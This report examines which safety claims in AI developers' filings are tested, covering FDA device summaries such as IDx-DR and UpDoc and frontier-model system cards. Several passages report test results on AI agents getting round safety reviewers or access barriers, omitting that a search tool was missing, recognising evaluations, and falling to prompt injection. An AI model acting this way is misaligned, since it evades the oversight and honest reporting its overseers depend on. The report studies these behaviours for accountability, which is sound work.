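# Which safety claims are tested in AI developers' regulatory filings

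## What developers file, and how to tell a tested claim from a stated aim

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) describe the safety of their systems in documents that governments require or receive. A maker of diagnostic software sends its evidence to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The developer of a large general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot or coding assistant, may have to report to the European Commission and publish a separate account under California law. In China, a company files a safety assessment with the internet regulator before opening a chatbot to the public.

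Such documents contain many safety claims, which are statements that a system has or lacks some property related to harm. Some report test results, while others describe what the developer wants the system to do or designed it to do, and the wording often makes it hard to tell which kind a claim is. "The model stays within its instructions" might summarise ten thousand trials or paraphrase a company policy. Before relying on that sentence, a reader needs to know which it is, and whether anyone outside the company could find out if it were false.

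### The filings

Five types of document matter most. They differ in who reads them and in whether anyone can hold back a release because of them.

| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it | What the public sees | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device summary | The manufacturer for most devices; the FDA itself for new types of device | The FDA, which also holds the full application | The summary, without the full application | Yes. The FDA must authorise the device |
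| EU technical documentation and declaration of conformity | The provider of a high-risk AI system | National authorities, on request; in some cases a notified body (an independent certifier) | At most the declaration and a short database entry | Usually no. Some products need a notified body's certificate first |
| EU Model Report | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models who signed the EU Code of Practice | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | Sometimes a summary | No |
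| California transparency report | Developers of models above a set amount of training computation | The public, through the developer's website | The report, minus permitted redactions | No |
| Chinese generative AI filing | The provider of a service open to the public in China | The Cyberspace Administration of China, through its provincial offices | An entry in a list of completed filings | In effect yes. The service cannot open without it |

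The FDA and the Cyberspace Administration of China can both keep a product off the market, but the public learns little more from the Chinese process than that a product passed review. California's reports are public and don't need approval. The European declaration of conformity is the provider's own signed statement that the system meets the law. For most high-risk systems, no outsider checks the technical file before the provider signs.

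### How the system card became legal evidence

The table has no row for the system card, the document that outsiders quote most often. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a developer's published account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards. It began as a 2019 research proposal by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google. They suggested that every trained model should come with a page or two on its intended uses, the data behind its test results and its accuracy for different groups of people. They tried the idea on a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments.

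General-purpose models fit that template badly. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) point out that the original guidance has a place for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety tests, and no rule tying each reported ability to a benchmark, a set of prompts and a scoring method. Developers decided for themselves what to include. By 2023, when OpenAI issued a system card for GPT-4, the document had grown from a page or two into a long report.

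Nobody could compel a company to publish a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that Google promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. The following spring, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card. OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", according to Fortune.

The card has since gained a legal use, because SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, lets a developer meet its reporting duty inside a larger document such as a system card. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the opening summary ties the risk tests to two company rulebooks: the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic adopted voluntarily in 2023, and the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy SB 53. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security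 Report* (2026) has nearly the same title as the European "Safety and Security Model Report", which suggests that Google now also drafts with European regulators in mind.

Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) write in *PASTA* that most regulatory audits of AI systems rely on documentation as their main evidence. They built a tool that compares a model card with five laws and policies in under two minutes for about $3. The tool's scores tracked expert judgment fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.63 on whether a system violates a provision and 0.76 on whether the provision is relevant. But because the tool only compares texts, a card that describes careful oversight could score well even if nobody ever tested the oversight.

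The public may also see less than an authority does. SB 53 allows developers to cut trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the published text. Developers need not publish a Model Report at all. Some developers split what they do publish across several documents. Google's model cards, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), give "essential information" on limitations and safety performance, while Google DeepMind puts the full results of its evaluations in separate safety reports. Anthropic refers readers to a Risk Report of August 2026 for its overall judgment that Opus 5.5 poses a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment.

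The text of a card can also change after release. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and amended it on three later dates that month. In one amendment it corrected health scores after finding a misconfigured evaluation, and in another it withdrew a comparison chart it thought was confusing. Anyone who quotes a claim from a card should therefore note the date.

### Three properties

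Safety claims range from the accuracy of a scan reader to the security of a data centre. Three properties recur across filings for general-purpose models and also matter, in a different form, for narrower products.

An honest system says what its information supports, admits uncertainty and does not deceive users or developers. In one test of honesty, OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message failed to mention the problem. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The actual failure rates can't be determined from this ratio alone, since a tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%.

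Deference means that a system stays within authorised instructions and accepts human correction, oversight and shutdown. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a feature called Auto-review uses a second model to block commands that it judges unsafe. OpenAI started each trial just after Auto-review had blocked a command. The agent could stop or look for a safer route, but it failed if it retried much the same command or exploited a badly configured reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of trials at maximum effort, while Astra never did.

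Misuse resistance is how well a system and its safeguards withhold help from people who want to do harm. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards it applies in the commercial product, and reported that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

These properties overlap. OpenAI says it tests for deception partly because a model that misrepresents its work hinders the people supervising it, so a failure of honesty can also be a failure of deference. Prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read, falls under both deference and misuse resistance.

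### Grading a claim

A claim is verifiable if the filing describes a test of it that could have shown it to be false. The strongest verifiable claims also include a pass mark, a result set before the test that the system must reach. Without a pass mark, a reader can see how the system performed but not what result would have made the developer hold it back. A claim is aspirational if it is an aim, a policy or a design intention with no reported test. A claim is absent if the filing contains no statement about the property.

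These grades measure how well a claim can be checked, so a badly behaved system can get a high grade. For example, Anthropic's admission that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often is as verifiable as any favorable claim.

OpenAI defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks, before it tested GPT-6 Astra. Astra reached that level, which obliged OpenAI to add safeguards, some of them for use inside the company, but did not count as failing a test. Astra's system card also mentions "blocking" alignment evaluations, which are closer to a pass mark because a model has to pass them before staff can use it internally. The passages that introduce these evaluations give no figure, so an outsider cannot tell from them whether Astra passed narrowly or whether the standard was low. A claim that rests on those passages is at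 best verifiable without a pass mark.

Reports of having found nothing are difficult to grade because their value depends on how thoroughly the developer looked. Anthropic, for example, writes that it has seen "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop new offensive cyber capabilities. OpenAI added a caution to its own card six days after publication, noting that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model will behave reliably elsewhere.

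Headline claims also tend to be broader than the tests behind them. "GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol," for example, is based on a dozen or so measurements, each of something narrower. The essay *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* suggests checking whether an outside reader can trace the reasoning from a measured behaviour to the safety claim, and from there to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Where the reader can't, it is fair to grade the narrow claim that the test supports and treat the headline as the company's opinion.

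Each grade should also come with a note of who ran the test and whether an outsider could repeat it. Dhar and colleagues, who reviewed 68 papers on how developers report evaluations, say that to make a test repeatable, the report has to name the benchmark, give the prompts and explain how the tester scored and combined the answers, since changing the prompts alone can change a score substantially. When they tried to fill in a standard form from public sources, they soon ran out of information. For one version of OLMo 2, an openly released language model, they could enter a safety score of 80.6 but put "N.A" in the column for the metric.

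OpenAI's health results are an example of better reporting, though they concern none of the three properties. The benchmark, HealthBench Professional, is public, so anyone with access to the model can rerun the test. OpenAI also states its penalty for long answers, which is 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so readers can check the published score. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the resulting penalty of about 3.5 points lowers its raw score of 68.2 to the published 64.7.

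A test run by an outside company is not necessarily repeatable. In collaboration with OpenAI, Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, measured Astra's resistance to prompt injection with 1,810 attacks from its own competition. The estimated rate of successful attack within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To check Astra's figure, a third party would need Gray Swan's selection of attacks and the same version of the model with its safeguards on.

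Some tests require access to a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes one from the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools, which read those states, reviewed transcripts of simulated conversations. A judge then scored from 1 to 10 how far the model had privately treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The score was 6 or higher for 43% of transcripts. The claim is verifiable because the description is detailed and the result could have come out differently. But Anthropic does not release the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so outsiders could take the readings only if the company gave them access.

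### Four claims about deference

The table applies the scale to one property, deference. The first claim is invented to show what a top-grade claim would look like.

| Claim | Grade | Who ran the test | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Before release the model must obey a stop instruction in at least 990 of 1,000 trials. It obeyed in 996." | Verifiable, with a pass mark | The developer | Yes, if the developer publishes the prompts and the scoring rule |
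| OpenAI: Astra tried to get round a warning in 19% of trials, against 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Verifiable, without a pass mark | OpenAI | Not from the description alone; the tasks are OpenAI's own |
| OpenAI: training aims at judgment that carries over to new situations | Aspirational | No test attached | Nothing to repeat |
| Qwen3-4B-Base: no safety result in the form that Dhar and colleagues filled in | Absent | No tester named | Nothing to repeat |

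The 19% comes from an evaluation that OpenAI built after Astra had finished training. Each trial put the model in an office setting just after it had met a barrier, such as an access-denied error, and the model failed if it looked for another way through. OpenAI describes the situations as mostly low-stakes and ran them without the outer controls that would plausibly stop many of the attempts. These details make the claim informative, but without a pass mark, readers have to judge for themselves whether failing about one trial in five is tolerable or serious.

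In a passage on training, OpenAI says it teaches the model, among other things, what common sense looks like when an agent acts on a user's behalf. This is a stated aim, and no result would contradict it, because a company could sincerely hold the aim and miss it completely. The card also contains tests, including the one about warnings, that bear on whether good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar settings. Each test is graded for its own finding, and its result does not make the aim a tested claim.

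Qwen3-4B-Base is a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Dhar and colleagues entered nothing under safety evaluations or third-party risk assessment, so they list no tests of deference or any other safety property. This is less surprising than it would be for a chatbot, because a base model has not yet been trained as an assistant.

### When a claim is missing

The absence of a claim from a document does not prove that the developer ran no test. When Fortune asked about the missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google spokesperson said that the company had carried out "pre-release testing", including what it called assurance evaluations, and that a report was on its way. If so, results existed for weeks while the public had none of them. The spokesperson's answer does not replace the missing claims, because the spokesperson attributed no property to the model and gave no result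 that could be wrong.

Second-hand documents add to the confusion. NVIDIA offers Moonshot AI's earlier model Kimi K3 on its developer site and publishes its own card for the model. The card's field for testing properties reads "Undisclosed", but the next field reports that Kimi K3 was evaluated on reasoning and knowledge. So testing did take place, even though the card doesn't describe the testing data.

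Sometimes a developer discloses what its tests leave out. OpenAI measured how its agents respond to messages from strangers' agents, but said that none of those measurements covers contact between several agents working for the same user, "a behavior we noticed in internal testing". That behavior bears on deference, yet the company published no number for it. A regulator with the power to ask for more might have one. Everyone else is in much the same position as if no test existed, since they cannot check an unpublished result or hold the company to it.

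### Four developers' cards

The evidence on developers' own tests comes from four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot AI. The first three are American and keep their model weights private, while Moonshot is Chinese and releases its weights for download. Releasing weights changes both what safeguards can achieve and what outsiders can check. The four companies also report in very different formats, so a property missing from one company's document may have a whole chapter in another's.

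This report compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 card of 22 September 2026. Anthropic's most recent card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and the report uses it only where reviewers quote it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews that card section by section. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the two are the same underlying model but only Fable has the strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

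A search in December 2026 found no card for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, so this section uses the October report on Gemini 4 Argon instead. Its table of contents lists chapters on misuse, on independent external testing, and on whether the model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms in them.

Moonshot AI's account of Kimi K3.1 Pro consists of a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (*Kimi-K3.1-Pro*) and a launch post (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, warns against reading the post as a technical report, since most of it lists benchmark gains. Maier does single out one frank section, on how the company measured and then reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. When Maier wrote, in late October, Moonshot had promised the weights but not released them, so nobody outside the company could check its figures. The weights are now on Hugging Face,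 and anyone who can afford the hardware to run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters can repeat Moonshot's tests in full.

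## What FDA device summaries show was tested

The FDA authorised its first AI-enabled medical device in 1995, and by late summer 2026 the total had passed 1,500, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Some of their public summaries describe a clinical trial, its passing criteria and the number of patients the software got wrong, while others contain no results. Much of the difference comes from the legal route each device took to market.

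### Three routes to market

Most AI devices reach the FDA through a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer argues that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The comparison covers intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). If the FDA agrees, it clears the device.

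For clearance, reviewers ask whether the new device is as safe and effective as the older one. The manufacturer does not have to show directly that either device helps patients. This comparison is good evidence if the older device was thoroughly tested. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) warn that otherwise the gap in the evidence passes from one generation of devices to the next.

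A low- or moderate-risk device with no suitable predicate can take the De Novo route, which requires the manufacturer to show with its own evidence that the device is safe and effective. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new category of device and writes "special controls" that later devices in the category must meet. High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the manufacturer to provide clinical evidence.

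Few AI devices go through De Novo or PMA, the two more demanding routes. Of the 691 that the FDA authorised up to July 2023, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and 3 through PMA. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) counts 168 more in 2024, 159 through 510(k) and 9 through De Novo. The FDA took a median of 372 days to review the De Novo requests and 151 days to review the 510(k)s, so a manufacturer that can find a predicate has a strong reason to choose 510(k).

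The predicate does not have to contain AI. The 510(k) devices of 2024 cited 141 different primary predicates, 50 of which were not on the FDA's list of AI devices. Comparison with a non-AI predicate can establish that the two products do the same job, but the older product's record will contain nothing about how a trained model fails, for example on patients unlike those in its training data.

### IDx-DR, claim by claim

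IDx-DR is software that checks for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. The FDA granted its De Novo request in April 2018. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph each eye twice, and the software returns one of three results: more than mild retinopathy detected, more than mild retinopathy not detected, or images too poor to assess. No doctor interprets the photographs first, so patients depend heavily on the software being right.

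*IDx-DR*, a page by the device consultancy Innolitics, reproduces the FDA's summary in full. The manufacturer, IDx, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. None had symptoms or an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training, about what an ordinary clinic could manage. At the same visit, a certified photographer took more detailed images with a different camera. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre graded those images, and IDx scored the software against their majority grade. Neither the photographer nor the readers saw the software's result.

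IDx required a sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the software flags) of at least 85.0% and a specificity (the share of people without it whom the software clears) of at least 82.5%. The software met both thresholds, flagging 173 of the 198 people who had the disease (87.4%) and clearing 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%). Five more missed patients would have put sensitivity below the threshold, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the trial is compatible with a true sensitivity below 85%.

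The summary also reports that 73 of the 892 people who completed the trial had no usable comparison, because either the software or the reading centre failed to produce a grade. One worst-case calculation assumes that all 35 people without a completed reading had the disease, which lowers sensitivity to 80.7%, below the pass mark. The FDA granted the request based on the main analysis.

The summary gives the number of people without a reading as 40 in one passage and 35 in another. The reported rate at which the software gave an answer, 96.1%, uses the first number. With the second, it would be 95.6%. The difference is too small for patients to notice, but outsiders can find errors like this only when a regulator publishes numerators and denominators.

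On the scale that separates verifiable from aspirational claims, the summary's main statements come out as follows.

| Claim about IDx-DR | Pass mark | Reported result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| It finds more than mild retinopathy | Sensitivity of 85.0% | 87.4% | Verifiable, with a pass mark |
| It clears people who do not have it | Specificity of 82.5% | 89.5% | Verifiable, with a pass mark |
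| Newly trained staff can take usable photographs | 80% of patients | 96% | Verifiable, with a pass mark |
| It gives a patient the same answer each time | None reported | 99.6% agreement over 235 sets of images | Verifiable, without a pass mark |
| Its controls guard against malware, data loss and attacks on the service | None reported | The FDA judged the evidence adequate | Not verifiable from the summary |
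| Follow-up visits will catch the patients it misses | None reported | None reported | Aspirational |

The agreement figure comes from only 24 people, whom three operators photographed ten times each on two cameras. The FDA writes that IDx supplied evidence that its security controls worked as intended. This implies some testing, but the FDA doesn't describe the attack or its result.

The claim about follow-up is more important than its place in the summary suggests. The software cleared 581 people, of whom 25, or about one in 23, had the disease. The FDA reasons that a later test should find most of these people, because retinopathy progresses slowly and doctors will recommend another screening. That is plausible, but the summary has no data on how many patients come back.

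One trial can also support several products. For a later version of the software, the company told the FDA that its changes did not affect clinical performance and referred reviewers to the original trial, according to Innolitics. For version 2.3, which the FDA cleared in June 2022, the company ran the software on data from the same trial and got a sensitivity of 87.69% and a specificity of 90.07%, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. Reusing the trial data is a sensible way to check whether an update broke anything, but it can't show whether the software works for patients who differ from the 2018 volunteers.

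The De Novo decision set special controls that require every later device in the category to report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, with confidence intervals, and to test how training affects users. The FDA cleared a competitor, AEYE-DS, through 510(k) in November 2022, and its file still includes a clinical study of 531 people with targets of sensitivity above 82% and specificity above 87%, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. A 510(k) can therefore rest on strong evidence when the FDA requires that evidence for the device's category.

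### How far the three properties carry over

Honesty, deference and misuse resistance are properties of systems that converse and act. Device summaries contain only relatives of them.

The measures closest to honesty are accuracy and stated limits. IDx-DR can also reject images, a crude way of admitting uncertainty. Of the 38 people whose images it rejected, 10 (26%) had the disease, about the same share as among everyone else, so it was not disproportionately rejecting sick patients. According to the label, IDx-DR does not look for glaucoma and works with only one model of camera. These measures don't test honesty, though, because software with three possible answers has no room to mislead. A wrong "not detected" is simply an error, since the software can't withhold something it has found. A chatbot can, and OpenAI tested for this by checking whether a model would mention that its search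 tool was missing.

Tests of deference to human control are harder to find. IDx-DR takes no actions, so it cannot resist a stop command, and human control depends on what the people around it do. The closest tests are human-factors studies, which check whether users can operate a product without dangerous mistakes. The IDx-DR study tested whether staff could take good photographs, but not whether a doctor who reads "not detected" stops worrying about a patient's eyes. The FDA addressed this kind of over-reliance, known as automation bias, through warnings on IDx-DR's label.

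The closest counterparts to misuse resistance in device regulation are cybersecurity and foreseeable misuse. Much of the misuse that IDx had to foresee is innocent. For example, a clinic might submit a scanned print or use the software to screen people for diabetes itself. The label forbids both, but the summary includes no test of how the software handles a forbidden image. Cybersecurity concerns malicious outsiders. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law Congress passed in 2022 requires manufacturers of internet-connected devices to have processes that give "reasonable assurance" of cybersecurity and a plan for handling vulnerabilities found after sale. Neither kind of evidence covers a user who wants the system's answer in order to hurt someone. A general-purpose model's advice might help such a user, though a retinal reading would not.

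### UpDoc, cleared without a clinical study

UpDoc is a phone app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. A clinician enters the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for adjusting the dose. Patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by typing, chat or voice, and the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules. The FDA (2025) released the clearance letter and the company's summary together, both dated December 2025.

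The predicate was d-Nav, an insulin calculator into which patients enter readings on a keypad. Both products fall under the category "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", which, despite its name, also includes software for drug doses. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) points out that the regulation for that category has no detailed list of special controls. It does not require manufacturers to run the kind of trial that retinal software needs.

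On clinical testing, UpDoc states only that "No clinical testing was performed." Under non-clinical testing, the company lists software, cybersecurity and human-factors tests and the standard or guidance behind each, but gives no results. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes the human-factors studies as adequate and the participants as representative of future users, but does not give the number of participants or the number of mistakes.

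The only numerical pass marks in the public record apply to UpDoc's future updates, not to the version that the FDA cleared. The FDA also cleared a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make listed kinds of update without a new submission. Before each update, UpDoc must pass 100% of its automated tests. Data imported from another source must match manually entered values exactly, and the dosing logic must stay deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

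Several of UpDoc's features resemble deference because they confine the software to a clinician's plan. By default, no adjustment may exceed 20% of the dose. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Repeated dose reductions trigger a clinician review. These claims describe the software's design, and for the public they are aspirational because no published test shows how often the lock engages when it should.

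The case for clearing UpDoc without a trial is stronger for its dosing calculations than for its conversations with patients. If the software only applies a doctor's rules to a patient's numbers, software tests can check the arithmetic far more thoroughly than a trial with a few hundred volunteers could. But if a patient says "one-fifteen" and the app records 150, the dosing rules will calculate correctly from the wrong number. Innolitics also sees the main danger as the language model failing to extract the right facts or pass them on. The public record contains no error rate for that step.

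Innolitics traces the product to a randomised trial at Stanford, published in December 2023, in which patients used a voice-based AI system to manage their basal insulin. UpDoc does not use the trial as evidence in its 510(k) summary, so a reader has no basis for applying those results to the product on sale.

### Counts across hundreds of summaries

IDx-DR's summary is unusually complete. Of the 691 devices the FDA authorised up to July 2023, the summaries of 323 (46.7%) don't state a study design, and those of 660 (95.5%) have no demographic information about the patients. Six devices (0.9%) had data from randomised trials. The published figure of 1.6% is a share of only the 368 devices with a stated design.

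| Devices | Feature | Number with it |
|---|---|---|
| 691 authorised from 1995 to July 2023 | A stated study design | 368 (53.3%) |
| | Demographics of the patients | 31 (4.5%) |
| | Data from a randomised trial | 6 (0.9%) |
| 168 authorised in 2024 | Both sensitivity and specificity | 49 (29.2%) |
| | Any mention of cybersecurity | 91 (54.2%) |
| | Race or ethnicity of the patients | 26 (15.5%) |
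| 1,357 authorised up to December 2025 | A linked, registered trial | 34 (2.5%) |
| | A trial with a patient-centred main outcome | 3 (0.2%) |

Safety assessments are more common in the summaries of De Novo devices than in those of 510(k) devices. Of the 691 devices, 20 were De Novo, and 11 of those (55%) have a safety assessment in their summaries, compared with 182 of the 668 (27%) cleared through 510(k). These counts include assessments that are little more than lists of activities. The entry for GE's Hepatic VCAR, for example, lists risk analysis, design reviews and performance testing as measures the company applied.

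Sensitivity and specificity suit software that decides whether a disease is present, but not software that sharpens a scan or outlines an organ before radiotherapy. Some of the 70% of 2024 summaries without these measures therefore had none to report. The 54.2% figure for cybersecurity is an upper limit on the share of summaries that describe a security test, because a mention can be as brief as UpDoc's, which is only the title of a guidance document. Reporting on patients has improved. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* puts the share of summaries that report race or ethnicity at 15.5% in 2024, up from 3.6% in the years to 2023.

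The largest count is the census by Abulibdeh and colleagues, which covers every AI device that the FDA had authorised up to 5 December 2025. They collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) pages and found 34 devices with registered trials. They call the trials prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, but they list four as retrospective in their table. That leaves 30, or 2.2% of devices. Radiology has 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

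Only three of the 34 trials had a main outcome that patients would feel, such as survival, a serious complication or the ability to live independently. Another 28 measured accuracy or some other stand-in for health, and three measured effects on workflow. The IDx-DR trial's main outcome would also count as a stand-in, because the trial showed that the software detects retinopathy, not that fewer people went blind. The trial was large for the field, since nearly three-quarters of the registered trials enrolled fewer than 500 people.

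The census probably undercounts trials because it relies on registration numbers in the FDA's pages. The FDA's summary of IDx-DR has no such number, although the trial is in the public registry. It is safest to read 34 as the number of trials an outsider can find starting from the FDA's records. Published research is also more common than the census suggests. Abulibdeh and colleagues found peer-reviewed papers from registered trials for 12 devices, but 272 of the 691 earlier devices (39.4%) had at least one peer-reviewed paper of some kind.

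### Recalls

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that if manufacturers skip clinical testing, faults may come to light after sale. They cite Lee and colleagues, who examined 950 AI devices and linked 6% of them to recalls. Nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The timing fits the idea that better testing would have caught the faults before the products reached clinics, but these figures can't show that missing trials caused the recalls. That would require comparing recall rates between devices that had a clinical study and similar devices that did not, and Abulibdeh and colleagues did not link recalls to their own list of devices.

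The reasons for recalls also weaken the argument. Among the 691 devices authorised up to July 2023, manufacturers recalled 40 a total of 113 times, including 27 recalls of a single device. Software caused 85 of the recalls. One product could bring up a different patient's scan during a comparison, and another could flip an image. Other recalls had nothing to do with AI, such as those for short battery life and for a lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. A trial of diagnostic accuracy might have caught the low sensitivity that led to one recall, but it probably would not have caught the problem with the grease.

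A lack of adverse event reports is also weak evidence that a device is safe. The FDA received 489 such reports for the same 691 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. All of them concerned 36 devices. People notice when a scanner stops working, but a clinic may never learn that software missed a tumour, and so may not report it.

### What the full files may hold

The FDA's public list provides "releasable information" and leaves out most of what applicants submitted, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. The IDx-DR file included software test protocols and pass and fail criteria that the public has not seen. UpDoc's reviewers read human-factors results but chose not to publish them. As with a missing model card, a summary without a study design does not prove that there was no study.

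The census team acknowledged to AuntMinnie that missing public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep" (*Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*). The team added that clinicians cannot read the FDA's own monitoring data. That is slightly overstated, because anyone can search the agency's database of adverse events.

The defence can explain why a summary omits results, but it does not cover every gap. UpDoc stated that it had no clinical results. Trade secrets cannot account for most of the missing accuracy figures either, since the FDA published IDx-DR's sensitivity, specificity and error counts without revealing how the algorithm works. Manufacturers write most 510(k) summaries themselves, and a manufacturer with good results would normally want doctors to see them. Still, an unexplained "adequate" in a device summary is stronger evidence than the same word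 in a company's system card, because an FDA reviewer has examined the full file, including evidence the public has not seen, and can refuse clearance.

### Generative AI

We can learn little about chatbots from the counts above, because the FDA has authorised almost no devices like them. On 10 June 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the agency did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, which produces text or images. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that on 25 June UpDoc announced clearance for what it called the first software device with patient-facing large language models. Later that summer a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had still not authorised a generative AI device.

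The government recognises no authorised generative AI device, but UpDoc says it sells one. The two statements may concern the same product. In the December 2025 documents, UpDoc and the FDA describe a "Conversation Service" and never mention a language model. When UpDoc made its announcement, the consultancy Innolitics could not tell whether it referred to that clearance or a newer one, but by August Innolitics was citing the December clearance as an example of a language model cleared through 510(k). The FDA may regard UpDoc as a dose calculator with a chat window, which would reconcile the two statements, but the agency has not publicly explained its position. A news search in early December 2026 found no later authorisation.

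Neither of two recent announcements is an FDA authorisation of software that drafts radiology reports. The FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay in September 2026, and the product uses a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. But it marks suspected abnormalities on an X-ray and does not write anything, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). In November, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced a breakthrough designation for software that does draft radiology reports. The designation gives a manufacturer closer contact with reviewers and a faster review, but not permission to sell the software.

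Other products reach patients without a device summary. MedTech Dive describes an FDA pilot scheme that exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. General-purpose chatbots are outside the FDA's remit, even when people ask them for medical advice.

The FDA's general guidance for AI devices is not binding. The agency published final recommendations on change control plans in August 2025 and on cybersecurity in February 2026. For generative AI, it has only a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on 18 August 2026 with 26 questions for the public. The FDA's page for the paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect from manufacturers.

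The ideas in the paper come much closer to the three properties than anything in existing summaries. The FDA takes the examination and licensing of doctors as its model. Nobody tests a doctor on every case that might walk in, and nobody could test a chatbot on every possible question, so the agency suggests benchmarks in ten areas. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists them:

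- False confidence about disputed or outdated medical information would count as a safety failure, which makes this a test of honesty.
- Testers would try to push the device outside its approved purpose with hostile prompts, hidden instructions and long conversations. A device that refused too much would fail as well.
- A device that takes actions would need human checkpoints before any step that nobody can reverse.
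- The test of communication would include automation bias, the risk that IDx-DR's human-factors study left out.

The remaining areas include medical knowledge, dose calculations and consistency across patient groups. Manufacturers would test the finished product in the form patients encounter, not just the underlying model. They would set their methods and acceptance criteria before testing and use graders independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. They would then gather some clinical evidence, ranging from a test on old patient records to a more demanding prospective study.

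That is a better specification than most AI developers work to, but it doesn't include a method for setting the pass marks. Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that acceptance criteria should follow from a product's design requirements, and that the FDA doesn't explain how to write such requirements for a system whose answers vary. IDx could aim for 85% sensitivity because every patient either had the disease or did not, but it is much less clear what score a device should have to reach on a test of whether it admits uncertainty.

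Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the agency asking whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after sale. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review and has lobbied for this change since 2024, argues that a study before launch tests only one fixed version of a product, whereas monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Both points are fair, but the first patients would carry more of the risk. The public summary would also contain less evidence at clearance, and that gap would remain unless the FDA later published the monitoring results. Lenz doubts that the agency will go through with the change, because it has suggested similar ones before and then hesitated to make them.

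Under another proposal, a developer such as OpenAI or Google could give the FDA a confidential file on its model, which device manufacturers could refer to in their own applications. According to Innolitics, the FDA would want the file to include the contents of the system card, known failures in healthcare, results for different groups of patients and a promise to give notice of updates. Submission would be voluntary, and the FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

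## What European conformity documents and model reports must contain

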